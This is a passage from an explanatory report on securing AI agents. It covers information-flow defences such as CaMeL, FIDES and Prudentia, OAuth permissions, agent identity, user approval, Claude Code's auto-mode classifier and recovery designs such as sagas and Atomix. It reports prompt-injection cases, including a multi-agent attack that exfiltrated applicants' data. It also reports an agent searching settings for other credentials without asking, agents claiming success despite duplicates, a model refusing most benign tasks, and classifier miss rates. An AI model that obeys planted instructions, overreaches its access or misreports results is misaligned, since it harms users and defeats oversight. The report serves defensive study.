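Endorsement also accounts for Randori's only two failures in 1,296 attacked runs. Both involved the same task and attack. The user asked the assistant to make the payment described in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The planner had endorsed the file, so the payment went through. The CaMeL paper reports the same case in its own tests and treats it as outside what CaMeL is meant to prevent. No label could have helped, because the real and the false request would come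 from the same file. The assistant would have to judge whether the request was plausible, so security would again depend on the model's judgment.

An attacker can also mislead agents that work through the screen by changing what they see. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, an advertisement that imitated a cookie notice got past a check for some types of banner, and a second attack evaded even the strictest check. The general problem, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call branch steering, is that a fixed program may still contain choices, and untrusted data can push it into the wrong one.

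### Policies, labels and leaks

The CaMeL paper also acknowledged that users would have to write and maintain the policies, and that users who face too many approval requests may stop reading them. Willison, who had worked on application security for two decades, still found such rules hard to think through and didn't expect ordinary users to be able to do it.

In CaMeL, a policy is a Python function that checks a proposed call and its inputs and returns yes or no. *CaMeLoT* (2026) objects that such a policy covers only the moment of the call. A rule about order, such as "secure the new table before giving up the old one", is hard to express as a check on one call at a time.

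In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Microsoft's Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in reply that users needn't write much, because FIDES's two basic policies are enough for most practical purposes. A company could then set them once for each tool. That seems plausible for a tool like "send email", where the recipient obviously matters.

The labels are harder to get right. In the FIDES tests, the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but it relied on knowing in advance where every attack would come from. A mail provider doesn't know this and would have to guess which fields an outsider can influence. Attackers could exploit any field it wrongly marked as trusted, but if it marked every field as untrusted, the assistant could hardly act at all.

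Labels also tend to spread to data derived from labelled data. In the dinner program, the new date comes from Ben's email, which Ben and the user may read, and from the calendar, which only the user may read. This means only the user may read the date, so a strict policy would stop the assistant from telling the guests when dinner is. FIDES can avoid this by allowing a message if the decision to send it was made in a trusted context. Here the user asked the assistant to tell the guests, and no outsider influenced that decision. But this exception doesn't protect users when their own request reveals more than they realised.

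Even a correct policy fails if the software loses track of a label. Garby and colleagues found two such leaks in CaMeL:

- The interpreter raises a value's label only when the program changes that value. If a secret causes the program to skip the change, the unchanged value reveals the secret but keeps its public label.
- When a policy blocks a program, CaMeL can try again in a loop that the interpreter doesn't monitor. Each blocked attempt can reveal one more bit of a secret, so many attempts could reveal all of it.

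They wrote Randori in a small language they designed. A computer-checked proof shows that the language's interpreter prevents leaks of this type. The proof covers how labels move through a program, but not whether the developer attached the right labels.

A larger gap is that CaMeL, FIDES and their successors treat tool descriptions as trusted, because the planner has to read them. A hostile description like the one in Invariant's WhatsApp demonstration would therefore reach the privileged model directly. Kolluri and colleagues put such attacks out of scope. Users of these systems would still need to know who made each tool.

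### When one agent hires another

Companies increasingly build assistants as teams, in which one agent passes parts of a job to specialists. CaMeL's protection doesn't automatically extend to such a team, even if every member uses it. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's designers, showed this with three agents running on GPT-5.2. The user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to go to a colleague, Julie, on Slack, and the attacker had planted an instruction in the database:

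1. The database agent fetched the records without its planner reading them, and returned them to the coordinating agent.
2. The coordinating agent had them summarised, again without its planner reading them.
3. It then put the summary into its request to the notification agent.
4. The notification agent treated that request as coming from its user. Its planner read the planted text as an instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address as well as messaging Julie.

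Each agent had followed its own rules, but untrusted text became trusted when it passed from one agent to the next. The fix is to give the agents separate channels for instructions and data, and to have the interpreter reject any instruction that contains tool output.

The researchers then divided AgentDojo's tools among specialist agents and ran 949 attacks per model. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with the two channels. On AssetOpsBench, the repair reduced utility by another 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

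GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks even without CaMeL, so stock attacks like these no longer show how much a strong model gains from the design. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack, perhaps because it associated AgentDojo's made-up apps with attacks. For the newest models, attackers who adapt to a defence are a stronger reason to use CaMeL than stock attacks are.

### Higher utility in 2026, and the state of products

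Kolluri and colleagues think the usual comparison is unfair to strict designs. Testers count a task as failed if a policy blocks a call, then compare the results with those of an unprotected agent that does everything without asking. But a careful company would make that agent stop for approval before each consequential action. A fairer test would measure how much each agent can do with the same number of interruptions.

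The agent Prudentia builds on FIDES and tells the planning model what the policies are. The model can then avoid opening a variable when doing so would restrict what it can do next. If it has to open one, it can ask the user to endorse the contents. For an email that lists ten tasks, the user endorses the email once instead of approving ten actions.

On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of the tasks without asking the user anything, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action. With o4-mini and approvals allowed, Prudentia completed 73.2% of the tasks and needed 19.2 approvals in total, while FIDES completed 75.7% and needed 36.8.

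Prudentia did even better on WASP, a test of agents that browse simulated versions of Reddit and GitLab. Attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the site and model. None diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent. However, the user's only tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post, and neither required the agent to read what strangers had written.

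Randori's results also suggest that an agent can keep its checks on without losing much utility, at least for banking. Its gains, like Prudentia's, come mainly from choosing more carefully when to trust a document. Both systems still require that choice, and a user who endorses a poisoned email approves all ten of its requests at once.

These results come from simulated apps, and there is much less evidence about products. Kolluri and colleagues describe OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's computer-use agent and GitHub Copilot as relying on people to confirm consequential actions. In the code editor Visual Studio Code, Copilot can run read-only tools without asking but needs permission to use others. This limit is much cruder than a label because it ignores where the data came from, and Rehberger's theft of an email through ChatGPT plugins used only steps that looked like reading.

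AI companies nevertheless agree that something other than the model has to set limits. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for companies, has a chapter on boundaries for agents' actions. It warns that a valid credential can let an agent into a system without establishing what it is allowed to do there, so security teams have to verify who the agent is acting for.

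## Permissions, identity and user approval in 2025 and 2026

An assistant's credentials usually come from OAuth, the standard that lets a user give one service access to another without sharing a password. When a user connects a mail account, the exchange goes like this:

1. The assistant's software sends the user to the mail company's login page, with a list of the scopes, or types of access, that it wants, such as "read mail" or "send mail".
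2. The user logs in and agrees.
3. The mail company issues an access token, a string of characters with an expiry time. It often adds a refresh token, which the software can later trade for new access tokens.
4. The software attaches the access token to every call. The mail service checks that the token is still valid and that its scopes cover the operation.

In *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, Flanagan (2026) notes that OAuth is nearly two decades old. For most of that time, the programs holding OAuth tokens made only the calls their programmers had written. An assistant chooses its own calls, so the token may be the only firm limit on what it can do in an app.

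### A whole mailbox for one dinner

"Move Thursday's dinner and tell the guests" requires very little access, but the scopes that apps usually offer are much wider.

| App | What the errand needs | What a typical token allows |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | See which evenings are free, and move one event | Read, change and delete every event |
| Mail | Read one thread, and send one message to three people | Read the whole mailbox, and send anything to anyone |
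| Booking | Change one reservation | Change or cancel any reservation, and make new ones |

The access also lasts too long. The task takes a minute or two, but an access token often lasts an hour, and a refresh token can extend access for months. If a planted instruction turns the assistant into a confused deputy during that time, the assistant can use everything listed in the last column.

Developers often ask for wide access because it is the quickest way to get a demonstration working (RK, *AI agents are exposing a security gap*, 2026). *Back to the Future* (Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, August 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, argues that agents make this old problem worse because they work faster than people and may try several unexpected routes to a goal.

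Narrow tokens also offer less protection if an agent can find others with broader permissions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that met a login error partway through a task and, without asking anyone, began searching settings files for other credentials.

### Permission for one errand

An extension to OAuth called Rich Authorization Requests lets software ask for a more specific permission than a scope. The assistant could request permission to change the time of one event, or to send one message to three named addresses, and the app would show the user that request. Another extension, token exchange, lets software trade a broad token for one that works at a single app and expires within minutes. Transaction tokens, which are still a draft, carry the details of the original request from one service to the next, so each service can receive less authority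 than the one before.

The assistant can't request exactly the right access at the start, because it doesn't know which thread matters until it has searched the mail. One solution is step-up authorization, in which the assistant starts with little access. When a call needs more, the app refuses it and names the missing permission, and the assistant's software then asks the user for that permission. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* lists step-up authorization among the topics that the July 2026 version of MCP addresses. The drawback is that the user has to answer another question in the middle of the errand.

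App makers would have to make most of the changes. A mail service that offers only "read all mail" would need to define finer permissions and explain them on a page people can understand. It would then have to check each call against the particular thread or recipient, and issue and cancel many more tokens. NIST says the technology for short-lived, narrow tokens already exists.

A company can also limit its own assistant without waiting for every app to change. *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?* (Stevens, 2026) works through an example on Google's cloud, deciding separately for each MCP server whose authority the agent should use. For some data, the agent gets a token in the employee's name that is good for one query. For BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, the agent uses its own identity. Ordinary software sends any email after the employee approves it, so the agent needs no permission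 to send mail.

Even a narrow permission is unsafe if the model takes an attacker's address from a stranger's email and fills it in, so the user or software like CaMeL still has to check the details of the action.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, attackers stole data from hundreds of companies through Drift, a website chatbot that talks to potential customers. They did not use prompt injection. Drift's owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that gave the chatbot access to the companies' customer records in Salesforce.

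The attackers had broken into Salesloft's GitHub account earlier that year. They later reached Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. Between August 8 and 18, they used the tokens to copy large amounts of data from Salesforce, then searched the data for more credentials, such as cloud access keys. Google's security researchers said the theft could have affected more than 700 organisations. Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler were among the victims. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens on August 20.

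Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. A token stands for a login that has already happened, so the attackers didn't need the customers' passwords. They also didn't need to fool a model or exploit a flaw in Salesforce.

Demonstrating Proof of Possession ties a token to a private key. The software signs each request with the key, and the app rejects a token that arrives without a matching signature. This stops a thief who finds a token in a log file from using it. It would have been less effective against the Drift attackers, who had enough access to the company's systems that they might have taken the keys too. Narrower scopes would have limited the damage either way, since a website chatbot rarely needs to export a company's support records.

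The maker of a popular assistant may hold tokens for millions of mailboxes and calendars, so a similar theft could be much larger. In September 2026, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that the guidelines cover how agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens.

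### Telling the assistant from its user

When the assistant moves the reservation, the booking service may be unable to distinguish it from the user. An OAuth token usually identifies the software that requested it. But many people give an agent their password, or let it work in a browser where they are already logged in, as users of Claude for Chrome do. The service then receives only the user's login.

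The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* explains that companies built bot-detection software to block automated visitors, and that it cannot check whether a customer sent one. A shop that blocks all automated visitors also turns away its own customers' assistants.

The confusion matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose the assistant cancels a prepaid table by mistake and the restaurant keeps the deposit. The restaurant's log lists the user as having cancelled. The user cannot prove otherwise, but the log is no longer good evidence that the user meant to cancel, so it is little help in deciding who should pay. NIST considers this loss of accountability especially serious for payments and health records.

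The usual proposal is to give each agent its own identifier and private key, and to issue tokens that name both the agent and the user. If an assistant cancelled a restaurant booking, the log would then record that the assistant did so on the user's behalf. The restaurant could also let agents make bookings but not cancel them, or block one faulty agent without blocking its user.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes giving agents identities that expire quickly and include facts that software can verify, such as a signature of the agent's current code and model. Apps would recheck them before every critical operation. According to *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, guidance from the US National Security Agency also calls for a registry of trusted agents and for denying access to any agent not in it.

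An agent that obeys a planted instruction still has a valid identity, so the log would correctly record that the assistant forwarded the user's mail, but not why. RK therefore recommends also recording what the agent read before each call. Identifying agents can reduce their users' privacy too. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks what identifying agents means for the people they act for. If an agent used the same identifier everywhere, shops could combine their records of what its user bought. Identifiers that change often would prevent this, but would make it harder for a shop to recognise an agent that had behaved badly before.

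### Standards work in 2026

By early December 2026, neither NIST nor the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, had finished a standard for agent identity. NIST opened the subject in February with a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. A set of design principles followed in October (Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*). NIST's cybersecurity centre is still collecting comments and has not settled what the project will produce, as NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* shows. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.)

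In PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), Doug Cossa says the US government also lacks a unified system for identifying agents across its agencies.

Minutes from a June meeting of the IETF's OAuth group record 32 drafts about agents and delegation in six months (IETF, 2026). Seven were about the mechanics of delegation alone. A participant, who had asked Claude to find all the drafts, called this overwhelming.

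In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) explain how to apply existing protocols to agents, without defining a new one. They work for companies including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division and Okta. An IETF group called WIMSE, which deals with identities for software, has adopted their draft as the basis of its own.

API Evangelist takes the draft as evidence that agent identity is mostly a solved problem and that the industry keeps reinventing the solutions. At WIMSE's June meeting, Yaron Sheffer supported the work but said it felt like a "shopping list of standards". Sheffer wanted it to explain how WIMSE's methods and OAuth fit together, according to the IETF minutes (2026). Both views are reasonable, because the parts exist but two companies could still combine them in incompatible ways.

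Permissions for chains of agents are less settled. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) suggests combining evidence of the user's consent with a record of each handover, but it is an individual draft that no IETF group has endorsed. According to its charter, the OAuth group plans to submit OAuth 2.1, an update of the basic standard, in December (IETF).

### How carefully people check

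Asking the user for approval could in principle stop any harmful call, whether the cause is a planted instruction, a hostile tool or a mistake. It requires no labels on data and no changes to the connected apps. It also gives the company a record that the user agreed.

User approval works only if the user reads the request. NIST compares careless approval to an attack in which someone with a stolen password sends login notifications to the victim's phone until the victim accepts one. An agent that asks too often also gets its user into the habit of approving requests without reading them.

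Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of the agent's permission requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) gives a figure of 97%. A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if 99% of requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user will accept 99% of them.

An experiment that Anthropic commissioned gives better evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

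The testers knew they were in a study and weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. People who got through 50 requests may also have been the fastest to click. Even so, 17% is a poor result for people who had barely started.

Many users avoid the requests. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions begin with all permission checks switched off. However, when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject 39% of the plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of them probably prefer a different approach, but they must have read the plan to know that. One question about the whole dinner errand may therefore get more attention than seven questions about its steps.

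A useful request has to show who will receive something, what they will receive, and where the instruction came from. Here is how that could look for the last call of the dinner errand:

| | The real message | A message that an attacker planted |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Ana, Ben and Chloe, at their usual addresses | An address the user has never written to |
| Data | "Dinner is now on Saturday at 20:15" | 200 messages from the user's mailbox |
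| Source of the instruction | The user's request, with the day taken from Ben's email | The notes in a stranger's calendar invitation |

Software can fill in the first two rows from the tool call, although the dialogs in Invariant's tests cut off the text and showed a bare phone number. The third row is harder because an ordinary agent doesn't track where data came from, as CaMeL and FIDES do. It would have to rely on the model's explanation, which may be false if the model has been fooled.

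SpruceID, an identity company, recommends wording each request for extra permission so that it makes sense out of context, which also helps anyone who reviews it later. RK would base the decision to ask on how much damage the action could do, regardless of how confident the model sounds.

### Letting software approve

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a classifier takes over most of the approving. It became the default for Claude Code on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and Anthropic began extending it to most Claude apps in late October. Anthropic described the original design in March:

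1. Tools that only read or search files run without a check, and so do edits inside the project's own folder.
2. A classifier examines every other action, including web requests and calls to outside tools. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not see tool results or the agent's explanations, so neither planted text nor a misled agent can argue with it.
3. A fast first pass flags anything that might be dangerous, and a slower second pass reconsiders what the first one flagged.
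4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

The second pass reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But in a test on 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped, it raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user.

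The miss rate depends heavily on the test:

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases of overstepping, March 2026 | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, March 2026 | 5.7% |
| 128 ambiguous tasks, in an independent test of the spring version | 81% |
| The commands from the experiment with 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic strengthened the classifier | 7% |

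The independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), used tasks that made the user's aim clear but not how far the assistant was allowed to go. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the 81% figure and notes that many risky changes were made through file edits, which the classifier doesn't check. The test was deliberately hard, but its tasks are also the kind where asking the user would be most useful.

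The classifier did far better than the human testers on clearly dangerous commands. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, and the testers caught only six of the 116 it allowed. Having the testers review everything the classifier let through would therefore have raised the total to 943.

Anthropic also found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of flagged real sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Its safety systems had flagged the sessions. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

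Automatic approval can also help against prompt injection. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, Auto-review, OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode, reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. None of 720 attempts worked against three recent Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% worked on average without it, so the classifier had few successful attacks to prevent.

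All of these figures come from coding agents, and they barely cover a problem that arises when an assistant has access to a mailbox. If the assistant writes to Ana, the classifier's input includes the address but not whether it came from the user's contacts or a stranger's email. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation and accepts it because the same design keeps planted text away from the classifier.

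A classifier could also reduce the number of requests that people have to read. If one call in 1,000 were dangerous and the March error rates applied, the classifier would block about 83 of the 100 dangerous calls in every 100,000, along with about 400 harmless ones. About one in six of the blocked calls would be dangerous, which is often enough to keep a reviewer paying attention. The other 17 dangerous calls would run without anyone seeing them. Anthropic still tells users to review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

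## Making chains of calls recoverable

A call that the user has approved can still fail partway. Suppose the restaurant in the dinner errand does not let customers move a reservation, so the assistant has to book a new table for Saturday and cancel Thursday's. It sends the booking request, but its software stops waiting before an answer arrives. The request may never have reached the restaurant, it may still be in a queue, or the restaurant may have booked the table and the confirmation got lost. The assistant sees the same timeout in all three cases, so it can't tell whether trying again would book a second table or giving up would leave the party without one.

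Some calls are harmless to repeat. "Set the dinner's start time to Saturday at 20:15" is idempotent, meaning it has the same effect whether it runs once or several times. "Book a table for four" and "send this message" are not idempotent, because each repeat adds another booking or message.

### Idempotency keys

Payment companies have the same problem, since a repeated request could charge a customer twice. Their usual solution is an idempotency key, a random string that the sender attaches to a request and attaches again, unchanged, to every retry. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains how one such company handles keys:

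1. When a key arrives for the first time, Stripe's server carries out the request and stores the result with the key.
2. If another request arrives with the same key, the server returns the stored result without acting again, even if that result was an error.
3. If the second request has different inputs, the server rejects it, in case the sender reused the key by mistake.
4. Stripe can delete a key once it is 24 hours old. After that, a retry counts as a new request.

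With a key, the assistant can retry the booking without knowing what happened to the first request.

| What happened to the first request | What the list of bookings shows | Retry without a key | Retry with the same key |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never arrived | No table | One table | One table |
| It worked, but the reply got lost | One table | Two tables | One table |
| It is still in a queue | No table yet | Two tables | One table |

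This only works if the booking service supports keys. A service that ignores them will book the second table. Shopify's *Idempotent requests* lists card payments and subscription billing among the requests that accept keys, but many services don't accept them at all. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2022) proposed a standard way to send keys to web services, but the IETF now lists the draft as expired. MCP lets a server label a tool as idempotent, but the label is only a hint and doesn't help with tools that aren't idempotent.

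Even when an app supports keys, somebody has to supply them. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes an interface for business software that requires a key on every call that changes something and computes the key from some of the call's inputs. If a model tries to create the same support ticket twice within 24 hours, the interface returns the first ticket. But a deliberate repeat can look just like a retry. Someone who orders the same lunch for a second meeting that day might get only the first confirmation again.

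### Checking before a retry

If the app doesn't accept keys, the assistant can check the user's bookings before it tries again. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how well this works. Li, a researcher at Microsoft, built six simulated services, including billing, mail and social media, and made specific calls fail in specific ways. A program then compared what the services had done with what the task required. The study covered nine recent models and 25,930 runs.

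When a service completed an action but its reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in only 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. When the request was still in a queue, they checked, found nothing, tried again and caused a duplicate in 56% of runs. When the network delivered one request twice, the action was duplicated in 74% of runs. The agent had received a normal confirmation, so it had no reason to check.

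Li proves that a better model cannot solve the queue problem. A request may be lost for good or arrive after a very long delay, and until it arrives, every check gives the same answer in both cases. An assistant that always gets the job done when the request is lost must send it again at some point. If the delay is long enough, the assistant will also resend a request that was only delayed, and the original will produce a duplicate when it arrives.

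Waiting before the check works if someone knows the longest possible delay. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour completed the action exactly once in 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. Having software attach keys raised the share to 94% and cut the average to a minute and a half. In a test of four models with several kinds of faults, letting every action accept a key cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. The models used the keys without being told to, and all the remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key on the retry.

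An unreliable way to check past actions can be worse than none. Li found duplicates in about 30% of runs when the service let the agent look up past actions and in 13% when it didn't. Without a lookup, the stronger models usually asked a human operator, who could find out what had happened. Automatic retries, which many software kits make without telling the model, did the most damage. They cut the share of tasks done exactly once from 72% to 50%. Users would rarely have found out about duplicates, because the agent reported success in 90% of the runs that contained one.

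These rates cover only cases where a fault has occurred, so they do not measure how often duplicates happen in ordinary use. They may also underestimate duplicates when instructions are careless. Every task included an instruction to do everything exactly once, and when Li removed it, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for the faults that a lookup can resolve.

A developer can also move the check from the model into the software around it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) gives each tool a check that returns "true", "false" or "unknown", and allows a retry only after "false". The check has to cover details, because an invoice can exist and still show the wrong amount. The paper reports far fewer duplicates, but the agent used for comparison had been instructed to retry without checking and to leave out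 keys. Strong models apparently do most of this checking already. When Li rebuilt the method, it left Claude Opus 5.5 at 77% of tasks done exactly once and raised the weakest of four models from 59% to 62%.

### What checks are worth over 20 steps

Let p be the chance that a step succeeds and d the chance that a check detects a failure. If the assistant retries once after each detected failure, the step succeeds with probability

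p + (1 − p) · d · p

The first term covers success on the first try. The second covers a failure that the check detects, followed by a retry that works. The table uses p = 0.95.

| Checks and retries | Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.950 | 36% |
| 90% of failures detected, one retry | 0.993 | 86% |
| 90% detected, unlimited retries | 0.995 | 90% |
| 99% detected, one retry | 0.997 | 94% |
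| 90% detected, one retry that works half the time | 0.973 | 57% |

Checks greatly reduce failures, but with 90% detection and one retry, about 69% of the failures that remain are errors the checks missed. No number of retries can fix those, so improving detection helps more than adding retries.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that retries are harmless and that checks never reject a correct step. Retries can do harm, as Li's duplicates show. Independence is also doubtful, because a model that misreads Ben's email once may well misread it again. The last row of the table shows how much of the benefit disappears if a retry works only half the time.

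The value of d also depends on the error. It is close to 1 for a rejected login but low for a silent mistake, such as booking a table for three instead of four. Typed inputs, which accept only certain kinds of value, catch an impossible date before the call runs. But badly formed inputs caused few of the failures in MCP-Atlas, where the tools already had formal input specifications, so stricter types alone would probably not help much. To catch the wrong party size, software would have to compare the booking with the guest list in the calendar.

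### Sagas and the dinner errand

If a step keeps failing, the assistant has to deal with the steps it has already completed. Database designers faced a similar problem with long operations, which locked records and made other users wait. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long operation into short transactions that each finish on their own. Each has a compensating transaction, such as a cancellation for a booking. The database system guarantees that either the whole sequence completes or compensating transactions run to amend the part that did.

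If step 4 fails, the system compensates for steps 3, 2 and 1, in that order. This does not fully restore the original state, as the dinner errand shows.

| Step | Compensating action | What may be impossible to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Book Saturday's table | Cancel it | A deposit |
| Cancel Thursday's table | Book Thursday again | The table, if someone else has taken it |
| Move the calendar event | Move it back | Nothing |
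| Email the guests | Send a correction | The guests' plans, if they have acted on the first email |

The assistant should therefore secure Saturday's table before it gives up Thursday's, and email the guests last. arc42's *Saga pattern*, a reference page for software designers, warns that nobody can retract an email sent too early. Once Thursday's table is gone, it is usually better to keep trying to finish the errand than to undo it. If the mail service is down, for example, the assistant can send the email an hour later.

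arc42 also describes a case in which a timeout defeats the compensation. The assistant could give up on Saturday's booking, find nothing to cancel, and leave Thursday's reservation in place. If the delayed request then goes through, the user has tables on both evenings.

### Undo for AI agents

People who approve each call in advance often miss dangerous ones. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that users instead check the result afterwards, as long as they can reverse it or the possible damage is small. The GoEX software, which carries out an agent's actions, can hold a database change open until the user accepts it, and it tracks files with Git, a version-control system. For other services, it keeps a list of actions and how to reverse each one. If an action is missing, the model suggests a way to reverse it, which may be wrong the first time.

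GoEX cannot recall a sent email, so it limits which services the agent can reach. It looks for the name of a service in the user's request and supplies only the matching credentials. A request to send a Slack message would not give the agent access to the user's bank. Patil and colleagues also wanted apps to offer dry runs, which show what a call would do without making any change. They published a design and working code but did not measure how much any of these measures helped.

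*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applied sagas to teams of agents that plan and book trips. It also stored the user's constraints outside the conversation and gave them to separate checking agents. In a case study that shows why, a family has to cook a Thanksgiving dinner for 6:00 p.m. and collect relatives from the airport, but one flight arrives three hours late. Claude 3.7's new schedule left the oven unattended and moved dinner to 6:30, although the instructions ruled out both.

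In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) present a system that handles recovery instead of leaving it to the model. RAC logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it, then looks for another tool that could do the job, and finally uses the log to undo the earlier calls in reverse order. It then adds a report to the context so that the model can continue. The researchers tested RAC on three tasks with failures that the instructions did not mention, running each task three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

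| Task | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs on machines that break down briefly | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Schedule jobs on machines that break down for good | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Book flights for three people when the third booking always fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Three runs are very few, and Perera and colleagues designed both RAC and the extra tasks. They also had to repair SagaLLM's published code before testing it. With the stronger GPT-5.4, the ordinary agent handled the permanent breakdowns every time, and no system ever managed the flights. RAC also treats any tool with no known opposite as having no side effects, which is wrong for a tool that sends email.

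*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs reversible actions immediately and prepares to undo them. It holds back irreversible ones, such as emails, and tells the agent they are queued. If the other steps succeed, it sends the emails, and if one fails, it discards them. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design that first makes changes to a private copy.

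The Atomix team ran 500 trials for each method in which a later problem meant that an email should not go out.

| Method | Emails that went out anyway |
|---|---|
| No recovery system | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Saved progress, with a replay after each failure | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email tool wrongly classified | 300 |

Every method also delivered the 500 emails that should have gone out, so Atomix did not succeed simply by blocking all mail. But its result depends on a developer classifying each tool correctly. Two older methods also stopped every email that should not have gone out, though they needed more code for each tool.

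Saved progress did much better in a test of recovery. The test used 30 shop tasks from τ-bench and gave each call a 30% chance of a fault, far higher than in normal use. Saved progress finished 53% of the tasks cleanly and Atomix 57%, a difference that could easily be chance. The other six methods, including sagas, finished between 0% and 7%. Saved progress therefore works well for resuming work after a crash, though it does little to prevent sending something twice.

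Atomix cannot make several irreversible actions succeed or fail together. If the assistant emails Ana, Ben and Chloe separately and the third email fails, the first two have already been sent.

### Fixed workflows and model-chosen steps

A developer can avoid some of these failures by deciding the steps in advance. For the dinner errand, ordinary code could fetch the event and the emails, ask a model which evening suits the guests, and then make the bookings in a safe order. The developer can test this code, attach a key to each call and write the compensating actions once. The model then makes one decision instead of choosing seven calls. If it gets each decision right 95% of the time and the code never fails, the errand succeeds 95% of the time instead of 70%.

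The failures in MCP-Atlas partly support this approach. Many occurred because the model stopped too early or chose the wrong tool, which a fixed workflow largely prevents. A fixed workflow would not help a model that misunderstands the request or misreads a result, and those failures are also common.

The argument for letting the model choose is that errands rarely go exactly as the developer expected. Ben might suggest eating at Chloe's house instead, and a workflow that always books a table would book one nobody needs. Perera and colleagues argue that developers cannot write recovery code for every path an agent might take. O'Reilly reports one consultant's account of a single project. The consultant, John Berryman, replaced a client's custom application with a general agent and written descriptions of how the client's experts work. He said it worked perfectly, and the experts could now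 read the instructions and correct them.

The best measurements are of plans that a model writes in advance, which differ somewhat from a developer's workflow. Perera and colleagues compared SagaLLM, which plans the whole task first, with agents that choose one step at a time. On five planning tasks where the instructions described the possible failures, nearly every run succeeded, but SagaLLM used 52,000 to 250,000 tokens per task, compared with 3,000 to 24,000 for the step-by-step agents. When something unexpected happened, SagaLLM had to plan again. In one test without limits, it went through ten rounds of planning and 5 million tokens before giving up.

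This is a stronger objection to elaborate planning than to fixed code, because a developer builds a workflow once and thousands of users can then run it. Fixed workflows suit common errands with few surprises, such as changing a reservation. For less predictable work, RAC and Atomix suggest a compromise in which the model chooses the steps and ordinary software handles retries, undo and the timing of irreversible actions.

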